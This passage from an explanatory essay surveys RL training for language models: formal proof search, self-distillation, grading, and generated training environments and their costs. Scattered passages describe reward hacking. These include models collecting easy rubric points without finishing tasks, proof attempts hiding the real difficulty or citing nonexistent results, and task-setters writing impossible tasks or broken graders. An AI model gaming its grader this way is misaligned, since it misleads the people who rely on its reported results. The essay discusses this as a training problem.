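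The method depends on a program that can compute the exact result of a move and then undo it. Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check step by step, offers something similar for mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that applied the method to mathematics. Its network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain. A search tries the proposals in Lean, which rejects invalid ones. Each step subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

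AlphaProof trains on every step of the proofs its search finds and discards failed attempts. Even one success after thousands of tries gives it a complete worked solution to learn from. Training also reduced the amount of search needed. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 search simulations each. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more simulations.

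### Practising on variants of one problem

Search finds nothing to learn from if a problem is too hard for the current network. For such cases, Hubert and colleagues had a language model write hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simplifications, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the variants and the target together. The network may be unable to prove the target at first, but it can sometimes prove many of the variants, and those proofs can supply steps that the target needs.

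They measured the results on past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
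| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From top to bottom, compute rises 360,000-fold and the share of Putnam problems solved doubles. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of this training on each. One was a problem that only five human contestants had solved. AlphaProof remained weak in combinatorics, where it solved 20 per cent of the past IMO problems, compared with 76 per cent in number theory.

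A later method trains on the target problem alone. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) gave an openly available model 50 rounds of RL on a single problem, with 512 rollouts in each, for about $500. This can work only if the reward varies by degree, as a program's running time does, so that attempts score differently even when none beats the record. Ordinary RL raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent result. The method therefore weights each rollout in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its reward. A larger β gives the best rollouts more influence on the update.

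Their biggest gain was on a program for graphics chips, which ran in 2,198 microseconds on one chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, they improved the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

In formal mathematics, general models have since overtaken models trained for a specific problem. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with access to AlphaProof on 353 open Erdős problems, and the agent solved nine. They then gave those nine to a simple loop in which a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The loop solved all nine without any training during the attempts, though it cost more on the hardest.

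*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop with an openly available model that had no special training for Lean. The model proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems at an average of 17 cents each. AlphaProof's 56 per cent is only loosely comparable, because its test covered only some of the years and published solutions may have been in the newer model's pretraining data, but the difference is too large for this to matter much. Solving these problems no longer requires the compute-heavy practice on variants, though it still requires the checker.

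### Partial credit and self-grading

Where no such checker exists, a developer can ask for more detailed grades. A rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria carries up to 10 bits if the answers are independent and evenly balanced. Adding them into a score from 0 to 10 reduces the maximum to 3.5 bits, but 64 failed attempts will rarely all have the same score, so GRPO can still learn from the differences. However, a model can learn to collect the easy points without ever finishing the task.

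Grading each step separately would yield still more feedback, but only if the grader can identify which steps are right. A valid step in Lean may not help complete the proof, and in ordinary prose even validity is a matter of judgement. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score, and Patel notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had trouble building useful step-by-step graders for its R1 model.

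A model can also grade its own work, which is promising for tasks where checking is easier than doing, such as crosswords. One method samples many answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. If there are two possible answers and each attempt is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 65 independent attempts is right about 95 per cent of the time. If each attempt is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 5 per cent of the time. Using more compute to sample more answers makes the result more consistent in both cases, but it improves accuracy only when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong.

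Nvidia's olympiad recipe trains on proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so it uses other models as judges. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* builds on an earlier DeepSeek design that also rewarded the model for assessing its own proof accurately, but Nvidia's researchers set the weight of that reward to zero.

### Turning feedback into corrections with self-distillation

Many environments return more than a grade. A program that crashes prints an error message with a line number, and a language model can usually make use of it when it tries again. On-policy self-distillation is a way of training this improvement into the weights. "On-policy" means that the model learns from its own attempts and not from someone else's. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it as follows:

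1. The model attempts a task x, producing an answer y.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, the software adds that attempt as a sample solution.
3. The same model, now acting as teacher, gets the task and the feedback together. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one and computes how likely each possible next token would be, given what it now knows.
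4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the teacher's probabilities with it.

The quantity to minimise is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities over the answer:

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, y_<t is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In effect, each token gets its own advantage, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the feedback and its probability without it.

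In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range ending at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities are close to the model's for nearly all of the answer, but lower at the end of the range. If the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 90 per cent and the teacher gave it 10 per cent, its advantage would be ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, while the advantages of most other tokens would be near zero. GRPO would have penalised every token in the answer equally.

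Hübotter and colleagues tested self-distillation on 131 recent problems from programming contests, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model solved 27.9 per cent of the problems before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after self-distillation, which is about ten more problems than with GRPO. Self-distillation also matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. In a shorter run, the model reached 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 per cent with its own successful solutions alone, and 48.3 per cent with both.

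The method can make progress before the first success. On questions so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving them, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. GRPO would have had nothing to learn from in nearly every group of attempts.

The gains depend on how well the model can use feedback. They were small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and an older model with 1.5 billion weights did worse than it did with GRPO. The teacher also needs to change slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues let it follow every update to the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually collapsed.

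Results elsewhere are mixed. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a test of a model with 120 billion weights on programs for graphics chips. Self-distillation scored 26.3 per cent with feedback from running the code and 30.4 per cent without it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) identifies a deeper problem, which is that a teacher that has seen the solution can confidently choose the right step, and a student trained to match it may learn to make the same choice without any grounds for it. Over long runs, this can leak the hidden information into the student's answers and make training unstable.

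He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, question whether the teacher passes on any knowledge. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with a teacher that could see a verified solution. When the smallest model moved closer to its teacher, its answers got shorter and its score on a 30-problem contest fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 per cent. A popular variant of the method raised scores, but they found that it worked by pushing the student away from the teacher, which made the student reason for longer.

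They then deliberately pushed the student away from the teacher. The largest model's score rose from about 26 per cent to 73.8 per cent. It still reached 71.5 per cent when the teacher saw solutions to unrelated problems, so the content of the solutions evidently contributed little to the gain.

This is strong evidence about worked solutions in mathematics, for models with their built-in long reasoning switched off. It doesn't explain the results of Hübotter and colleagues, who found that self-distillation scored higher than GRPO in science and tool-use tests with answers less than a third as long on average. Extra reasoning therefore cannot be the cause of the higher scores. An error message also gives the teacher specific information about the student's own attempt, which a finished solution does not.

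### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

Patel hopes that self-distillation will let a model keep what it learns on the job. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compares how much a model stores per token during a session and in its weights. Llama 3 70B keeps 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token it reads in a session. Its weights are 70 billion 16-bit numbers trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.075 bits per training token, or about 35 million times less.

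The comparison shows why a session can preserve so much detail and why nobody can extend one indefinitely. The model stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. These results add no information to the text, since the model can recompute them from it, and a token of text carries at most about 17 bits. Self-distillation transfers to the weights only the difference that the session makes to the model's predictions, which is far smaller than the stored results and closer to what a person keeps from a week's work.

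In Patel's proposal, a model works alongside someone for a week, and the person gives a thumbs up or down at the end. After a thumbs up, the model without the week's history is trained to match the predictions of the model with it. This requires no automatic grader. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with demonstrations. The teacher is the model after it has read an expert's example, and the student is the same model without the example. The student learned new skills better than by imitating the expert directly, and it forgot less of what it could already do.

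### One real outcome and no reliable grader

All of these methods are weakest on tasks like writing the closing argument for a trial. A model can draft a thousand versions, but the court hears only one. The verdict may come months later, and it also depends on the evidence, the jury and the other side's lawyer. To train on the other 999 drafts, a developer needs a substitute grader, which will probably be another model.

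Suppose 2 per cent of drafts are good, and the grader passes all of them and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A group of 64 then contains on average 1.3 good drafts that pass and 6.3 bad ones, so five out of six passes are mistakes. With 6,400 drafts the proportion is the same. GRPO would estimate its advantages more precisely, but they would still be based on which drafts the grader passes rather than which are good.

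The grader's mistakes do more harm if they have a common cause. For example, a grader might pass every draft that cites enough precedents, but pass careful drafts with few citations only when they are good. Each update would then make heavy citation more common, and the grader's error rate would rise as training goes on.

Tsoukalas and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their search for proofs. They used a language model to rank unfinished attempts, then examined some of the top-ranked attempts at problems their agent had failed to solve. Many hid the whole difficulty in one unproved intermediate statement. Others relied on nonexistent results, supposedly from the mathematical literature. Explicit instructions not to hide the difficulty made no difference. Lean rejected all of these proofs, but courts have no comparable way to check an argument automatically.

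This is why Greenblatt lists robust self-verification as a weakness of current AI systems separate from sample efficiency. He means the ability to judge one's own work reliably, even when training pushes against the judgement. A model that could learn from a single example would still learn the wrong thing if it misjudged that example. Self-distillation has the same weakness, even though it needs no grade. If the model concludes from a lost case that it should have cited more precedents, training puts that conclusion into the weights whether or not it is true.

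Comparing a grader's verdicts with real outcomes is ultimately the only way to find out how good it is. About ten outcomes would usually be enough to distinguish a grader whose approvals are right 90% of the time from one whose approvals are right 50% of the time, if each outcome faithfully reflected the quality of the work. Collecting ten outcomes would take a decade at one trial a year.

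## How training environments are generated

A model can attempt the same bug fix a thousand times because its developers can copy the software and start again, which isn't possible with a real court trial. Generated environments extend this kind of repetition to other work. The model learns no more from each attempt than before, but it can make far more attempts, nearly all of them inside a data centre.

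### What an environment has to supply

An environment has a state, meaning everything that the model's actions can change, and rules for how it changes. If s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the model's action, the next state is

s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)

In a copy of a shopping site, the state includes the catalogue, the basket and the orders so far. The actions are clicks and typed text, and T is the site's own code. The environment also needs a reset, which returns the state to a chosen starting point.

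A task adds an instruction, such as "order the cheapest blue kettle", and a grader. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), the grader is a Python function that reads the starting state, the current state and any answer the model gave, and returns pass or fail. Checking the state is safer than relying on the model's account, because the grader can check that the order exists when the model claims to have placed it.

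Counts of environments are hard to compare between reports because the number of tasks per environment varies so much. Barber and Denain note that one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task because setting up another environment costs little.

### Work that can be repeated

A skill can be hard to practise even when its outcome is easy to check. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models have improved more slowly at computer use (operating websites and programs as a person would) than at coding. Software can check whether an item was ordered about as easily as it can check whether a program passes its tests. He partly blames a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the length of video, an hour of which takes up about a million tokens. But he thinks people underrate another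 cause. Computer use is less "grindable", meaning that developers can't easily run many attempts at the same task in parallel from the same starting point.

A thousand copies of a model can each attempt a coding task on an identical copy of the software. They can't all go through the checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Even if it didn't, prices and stock would change between attempts, so GRPO would reward some attempts for luck.

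Developers can get around this problem by building their own copies of Slack, Gmail and shopping sites. Patel calls the work laborious, but expects rapid progress in computer use once models can write faithful copies themselves. He sees no such remedy for building a business, trading in the markets or winning an election, because nobody can rerun them, just as nobody can rerun a trial.

A fair comparison requires the same starting state and the same odds for every attempt, but the outcomes can differ. Patel asks for a deterministic simulator, which is stricter than necessary. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes simulated tools designed to sometimes fail or only partly succeed.

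Repetition on this scale takes a lot of engineering. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, from 1.5 million stored disk images while training and testing a later model. Its software can save a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. This speed is useful because a sandbox can spend about 98 per cent of its time waiting for the model's next action. The software can also copy a finished sandbox so that the grader can run tests in the copy without disturbing the original.

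### Environments built by people

The most direct way to get an environment is to pay someone to build it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a market of more than 35 companies that do this. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) Some companies hire programmers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. Others copy workplace software and combine several products, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change on Slack while the model is halfway through a programming task. Accountants, doctors and lawyers then write the tasks, the expected solutions and the marking schemes.

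People can supply knowledge of a job that nobody has written down, but their work is hard to check at scale. Barber and Denain interviewed founders and researchers, who said finding experts was easier than managing them. One worried that contractors were handing the work to language models. A researcher at an AI lab complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful.

Experts can also provide only the starting material. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), they review real work scenarios from the semiconductor industry, and software turns these into interactive environments with multi-step tasks.

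### Environments derived from code repositories

A code repository stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. Many changes arrive as pull requests, which are proposed edits that usually come with a description of the problem and tests that check the fix. Software can restore a project to its state just before such a change. The description then becomes the instruction, the tests become the grader, and the original programmer's edit serves as a sample solution.

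A public dataset called SWE-rebench applies this method to projects in the Python language, and Kourabi and Patel set out how its pipeline works:

1. It starts with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories whose licences allow reuse.
2. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well enough, that affect more than one file and that add or change tests.
3. A language model reads the project's set-up files and writes a recipe for installing it, with the version of Python, the other software it needs and the command that runs the tests.
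4. The pipeline installs the project in an isolated container and runs the tests with and without the original edit. At least one test must fail without the edit, all the failing tests must pass with it, and no test that passed before may break.

This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the pull requests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek applied nearly the same test to millions of pairs of problem reports and pull requests in several programming languages. DeepSeek used its own model to do the installing and trained on 24,667 of the resulting tasks.

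Once a project runs, developers can create more tasks by breaking it on purpose. Another dataset, SWE-smith, creates bugs by having a language model insert subtle mistakes, deleting loops or swapping the branches of a condition by fixed rules, undoing old pull requests, and combining small bugs into larger ones. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that also writes a matching bug report. In CLI-Gym, one of many systems surveyed in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), agents deliberately break a working command-line environment, and the resulting errors become training material.

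*IQuest-Q1* (2026), the technical report on a model with 320 billion weights, shows how extensively developers were generating environments by October. The developers built more than a million runnable instances from repositories, had an agent attempt each one, and used the valid attempts as training text. For later stages, they used their own model to build coding environments. In each task, the sample solution must pass and an attempt that does nothing must fail. Local stand-ins replace outside services so that the task behaves the same way every time. The pipeline measures each task's difficulty through repeated attempts and adds requirements to any that are too easy.

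### Environments made by fixed rules

An ordinary program can also generate tasks. To make a sudoku, it fills in a complete grid, which serves as the answer, and then removes some of the numbers. It can make as many puzzles as a developer wants, and can make them harder by removing more numbers. Moonshot used sudoku, number puzzles and Morse-code decoding to train Kimi K2. However, generating more sudokus adds little variety because they all exercise much the same skill.

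One way to add variety is to keep the underlying problem the same and have a language model write the rest of the environment. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) uses a model to write environments in 28 subject areas around mechanisms with known solutions. Its pipeline accepted 65.6 per cent of the environments at the first attempt and produced 3,300 in total. But they use only eleven families of mechanism, three for training and eight for testing, so the settings vary much more than the problems.

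### A model-written environment, step by step

The most ambitious pipelines have a language model write everything, including the data, the tools, the task and the grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives an unusually full account of one, with planning a trip as its example:

1. An agent receives a category of task and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates relevant data, such as hotels, restaurants and sights in Chinese cities, and stores the data in a database.
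2. It writes tools for the task. The trip planner has fifteen, including one that lists the hotels in a city, one that looks up the weather on a given date and one that submits the finished itinerary.
3. It proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent revises either function until the solution passes.
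4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both functions each time and adding new tools when the existing ones are not enough.
5. DeepSeek then trains its model on the results and keeps only tasks that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

The finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or sight. The rules for the second day depend on the hotel's price. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and each have a rating of at least 4.0, and the afternoon sight's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan.

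Such a task is much easier to check than to solve. If the database has ten cities, each with 20 hotels, 30 sights and 50 restaurants, about 2 × 10²¹ itineraries are possible, but the grader can check any one of them with only a few dozen comparisons.

The solution function may use only the tools and ordinary logic, and can't read the database directly, so a model with the same tools could find the answer. The pipeline in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* instead writes the grader first and then a database to suit it. Its sample solution has access to the whole database, so it proves that an answer exists but is weaker evidence that a model could find it with the tools.

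DeepSeek's last step removes impossible tasks and some that are just very hard. A task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of being kept. The step counts any solution the grader accepts as a success, including wrong ones accepted by mistake.

The process left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, about 5 per cent of the 85,267 agent tasks that DeepSeek lists. The largest group is 50,275 questions that have to be answered by searching the real web. An agent explores an obscure subject and writes a question about it, and several other agents try to answer it. DeepSeek keeps the question only if its reference answer is right and all the other agents' answers are wrong.

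Moonshot's earlier pipeline for Kimi K2 relied more on imitation. Moonshot collected over 3,000 real tools, had language models invent more than 20,000 others, and created thousands of agents with different sets of tools. Language models simulated both the users and the tools (the problems with this are covered later). Another model graded each attempt against a marking scheme, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to imitate the successful ones. For coding, where accuracy mattered more, it used real sandboxes.

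By 2026, fully generated collections were much larger. *AgentMercury* (2026) has 43,300 tasks set in 4,326 invented companies, with an average of 16 tools per company and graders that inspect the company's database. A training run of 200 steps used only 3,200 of these tasks, or 7.4 per cent, so the supply of tasks no longer limits runs of that length.

### Tasks that a model sets for itself

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, so its opponent is always as strong as it is and the games get harder as it improves. A language model can get a similar effect by writing tasks for itself and other agents to solve. But if the model is rewarded only for making tasks difficult, its best strategy is to write tasks that are impossible or have broken graders.

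*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) deals with this by rewarding the task-setter for correctness as well as difficulty. A task counts as correct if there are no serious flaws in the problem, the environment, the grader or the way they fit together. DeepSeek repeatedly trains its model on these two rewards to make it better at constructing tasks.

For coding tasks, the first agent examines a repository, or a session in which the model did badly or faced a very complex task. It decides whether the project can run in a container and whether software can check the result, then picks a starting point and designs several substantial changes. A second agent installs everything, writes the tests and instructions, and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several different agents then attempt the task. An inspector reads their attempts and looks for faulty tests, factual errors, instructions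 that don't match the grading, and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them, adjusts anything too easy or too hard, and sends the task through the checks again. Whenever a later training run uses the task, the new attempts give more evidence of whether it is sound.

This is a looser form of self-play than AlphaZero's, because the raw material comes from real projects and real users, and no exact rules determine whether a task is fair. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training to better generated data and environments. But the same report shows that scores rose as the company used more compute for RL, so longer training may explain some of the gains.

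### What environments cost

Barber and Denain got input from 18 people in early 2026 or shortly before. Several of them said a human-built task costs $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task could, in rare cases, cost $20,000. If a lab wants to be the only buyer, it pays four to five times as much. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

Generated tasks are far cheaper. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a pipeline that produces computer-use tasks, and includes the cost of checking them.

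| Item | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Task built by people | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Generated computer-use task | $0.93 to $1.01 | *SCALECUA* |
| Generated environment around a solved mechanism | $0.01 to $0.03 | *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* |

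The last two rows leave out the wages of the researchers who designed the pipelines, and some of the human-built items are far more elaborate than anything the cheap pipelines make. Even so, the cost gap between human-built and generated tasks is several hundredfold, so a pipeline could discard many of its tasks and still be cheaper.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that labs should not want cheap tasks. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their calculation assumes that an attempt at a task will soon take 500,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million, and that each training run makes 64 attempts:

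500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If the lab uses the task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to spend that much running a task that cost only $100 to make. In August 2025 they forecast that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They expected labs to move away from rule-generated tasks and low-paid contractors, and towards experts who would spend months on the work.

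The compute figure is probably too high because it uses the $15 that customers paid for the output of xAI's Grok 4 model, rather than the cost of running it. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that training on one hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute. But he also thought a company could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the compute to train with it, to within a factor of ten. He calculated that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

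The forecast was fairly accurate at first. The highest prices that Barber and Denain found in early 2026 come close to it, and Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that labs still relied mainly on data made by people. By late 2026, however, the developers that publish their methods were generating environments automatically instead. DeepSeek and the makers of IQuest-Q1 generate coding tasks in bulk, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes thousands of generated environments for office work. The leading American labs say much less about their environments, and may still be buying expensive ones.

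Erdil and colleagues were right that a bad task can waste far more in compute than it cost to make, but a task doesn't have to be expensive to be good. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6 per cent of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments were solvable. Suppose a generated task costs $1 to make, a human-built one costs $2,000 and always works, and each uses $2,400 of compute. If 48.6 per cent of the generated tasks work, each useful one costs about $4,900 including compute, compared with $4,400 for the human-built task. If checking raises the share that work to 90 per cent, the cost per useful generated task falls to about $2,700.

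A lab could reduce the waste further by dropping a task after one run in which every attempt failed. A task whose grader passes wrong answers is harder to spot, because its scores go up as if the model were learning.

### How far models can build environments unaided

Greenblatt doubted in September 2025 that models would soon build good environments mostly on their own, with people only making suggestions. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environment, so a model would need to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected models to reach that level in about three years. He still expected them to help substantially before then, and saw no reason for a sudden jump at some threshold of ability.

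Models have since taken over much of the construction, but they are less reliable at judging whether the environments work. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes building an environment as "the easy half" and finding out that it is wrong as the hard half. Its environments are made of reusable parts from real sources, so a fault in one environment can be traced to a part and fixed wherever that part is used. One round of repairs raised the yield from 71.6 to 88.3 per cent. A model still writes each request, grader and sample solution, and an agent diagnoses the faults.

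Models are particularly weak at writing graders. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a task and its environment and asked each to write a grader that would accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 on normalised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to rejecting valid solutions and accepting invalid ones. A perfect grader would score 100.

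The graders were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, partly because many were far too strict. Most of the wrong rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from graders that accepted none of the solutions they were tested on. Some required a file format or tool that the task didn't mention. The models often missed these mistakes because they tested the grader on solutions that made the same assumption, or never checked that any correct solution passed.

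The pipelines for DeepSeek-V3.2 and IQuest-Q1 require the sample solution to pass the grader, which easily catches graders that reject everything. But if the same model writes the solution and the grader, both may rely on the same unnecessary assumption, for example that the answer must be in a spreadsheet. The sample solution then passes, but the grader penalises valid answers submitted as text files. Solutions from other sources are a better test of the grader.

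*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has a varied group of agents attempt each computer-use task. A language model and a separate agent judge the attempts alongside the grader, and a task must pass five checks of its difficulty, solvability and grader reliability. In *SCALECUA*, 94.5 per cent of the generated graders ran successfully with every checking stage in place. Removing the model that reviews the graders lowered this by 32.2 percentage points, and removing the agent that fixes them lowered it by 16.4. A grader that runs can still mark incorrectly, so these figures are better evidence of working code than of fair marking.

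The evidence goes against Greenblatt's three-year estimate for coding tasks, and probably for simple office software. Within about a year of his essay, models were producing such environments in bulk, and DeepSeek credited them with most of its post-training progress. His doubt is better supported for new classes of environment. DeepSeek's researchers designed the pipeline, assigned each agent's role, and chose the standards a task must meet. They describe the model's ability to construct tasks as "far from perfect".

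Pipelines that generate environments also depend on real work as a source of what to build. For office tasks, DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use the latest model in their daily jobs and volunteer records of those sessions. The pipeline copies the tools that appear in the records and reconstructs the situations in which the model failed, so that later versions can practise them. It can't do this for a workplace whose software and problems never appear in the records.

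## Whether skills from generated environments carry over to real work

No collection of generated environments can include every company's software, records and odd requests, so its value depends on transfer, or how much practice in one setting improves performance in another. A model that practised on a copy of a shopping site may get better at new orders on the same copy, at using other simulated sites and tools, or at buying things for a real customer. The gains are usually large and easy to show on the same copy but much smaller on unfamiliar simulated tools, and few experiments directly measure gains on real work.

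### New tasks in a familiar environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in five text-based environments. The model buys products in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft-style items in TextCraft, does household chores in AlfWorld, and moves around a grid in BabyAI.

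Each environment's tasks were divided into easy and hard ones. After training on only the easy WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-weight model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The models also needed fewer turns after training. The smaller model averaged 10.8 turns per BabyAI task before training and 4.2 after training on the easy ones.

The results on SearchQA were less encouraging. Training on easy questions raised the larger model's score on hard questions from 10.4 to 21.1, and even training on the hard questions themselves raised it only to 27.0. Xi and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the SearchQA failures involved guessing or making things up, which suggests that training had not taught the models to rely on the search tool.

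A model's progress on tasks like those it trained on is fairly predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits curves that predict how a model's accuracy on new tasks from its training distribution changes as compute grows. It reports that this accuracy correlates with scores on other tests, but leaves a full account of generalisation to later work.

### Unseen environments

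Xi and colleagues then tested each model in the four environments where it had not trained. These are the gains of the 7-billion-weight model over its untrained version, in points out of 100:

| Training environment | Gain in the same environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |

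On average, the model gained 41.5 points in environments it had trained in and 3.4 points in others, about a twelfth as much. Gains were larger between some similar environments. Training in SearchQA raised the score in WebShop from 28.6 to 47.1, because both depend on searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details.

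Each of these models had practised in a single environment, which is a hard test of transfer. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) varied the number of environments and kept the training set-up the same. Their environments are hand-designed programs that generate problems, such as sorting a list, finding an antiderivative or completing a sudoku, which the model has to solve without running any code. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments respectively, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments.

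All four models did better on unseen environments when they had trained on more environments. A single environment can generate endless problems, so the benefit must have come from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems. But the 50 test environments had the same designers and format as the training environments, which makes them an easier test than software from elsewhere.

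Zeng and colleagues also tested the models on outside benchmarks. They started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that had already trained on about 136,000 problems until its scores levelled off. Training it on 400 of their environments for 1,100 hours of H100 time raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 hours on the original problems raised it by 0.49. This comparison favours almost any new material, since the model had stopped learning from the old problems. In a fairer comparison, they started from a model with no previous RL for reasoning and used the same set-up to train it on either their environments or a respected collection of 103,000 mathematics problems. The model trained on the environments scored about two points higher.

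These gains are modest, but they came from exercises that look nothing like the tests, which suggests that varied practice can improve reasoning in general. They don't show whether practice with fifty simulated office programs would help an AI system use a new one.

### Learning the habits of the generator

Skills can fail to transfer when a training environment has regularities that real work lacks. OpenAI gives the example of a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. Running right and going for the coin earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. If the coin is then moved, an agent that has learned to run right will miss it.

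Training in BabyAI had a similar effect in the experiments by Xi and colleagues. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the larger model came to depend on the list. WebShop provides no such list, and the model's score there fell from 28.6 before the BabyAI training to 10.3 after it. Training in TextCraft first didn't prevent a drop. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

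The order of training also mattered. Models trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in AlfWorld than models trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with the more helpful environment works as an easy-to-hard curriculum.

Generated office software could easily teach such habits. If every simulated outage has only one cause, a model can learn to stop looking once it finds one. If every customer record is complete, the model never has to notice a missing field. The instructions may also be too explicit, because pipelines often spell out every step of a task to make sure that a model can solve it. A real colleague might just write "move my Thursday thing to after lunch" and expect the reader to find the meeting.

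Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, try to correct this by rewriting the instructions. Their pipeline first chooses a chain of tools that depend on one another, as when booking a hotel requires an identifier that only the hotel search returns. A language model writes a request that needs those tools, then revises it to refer to things indirectly, leave out steps the agent can infer, and add some reasonable ambiguity. An agent carries out the request in the environment to obtain a checked sequence of tool calls, which gives the grader a definite reference even though the request is ambiguous.

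### More environments or better ones

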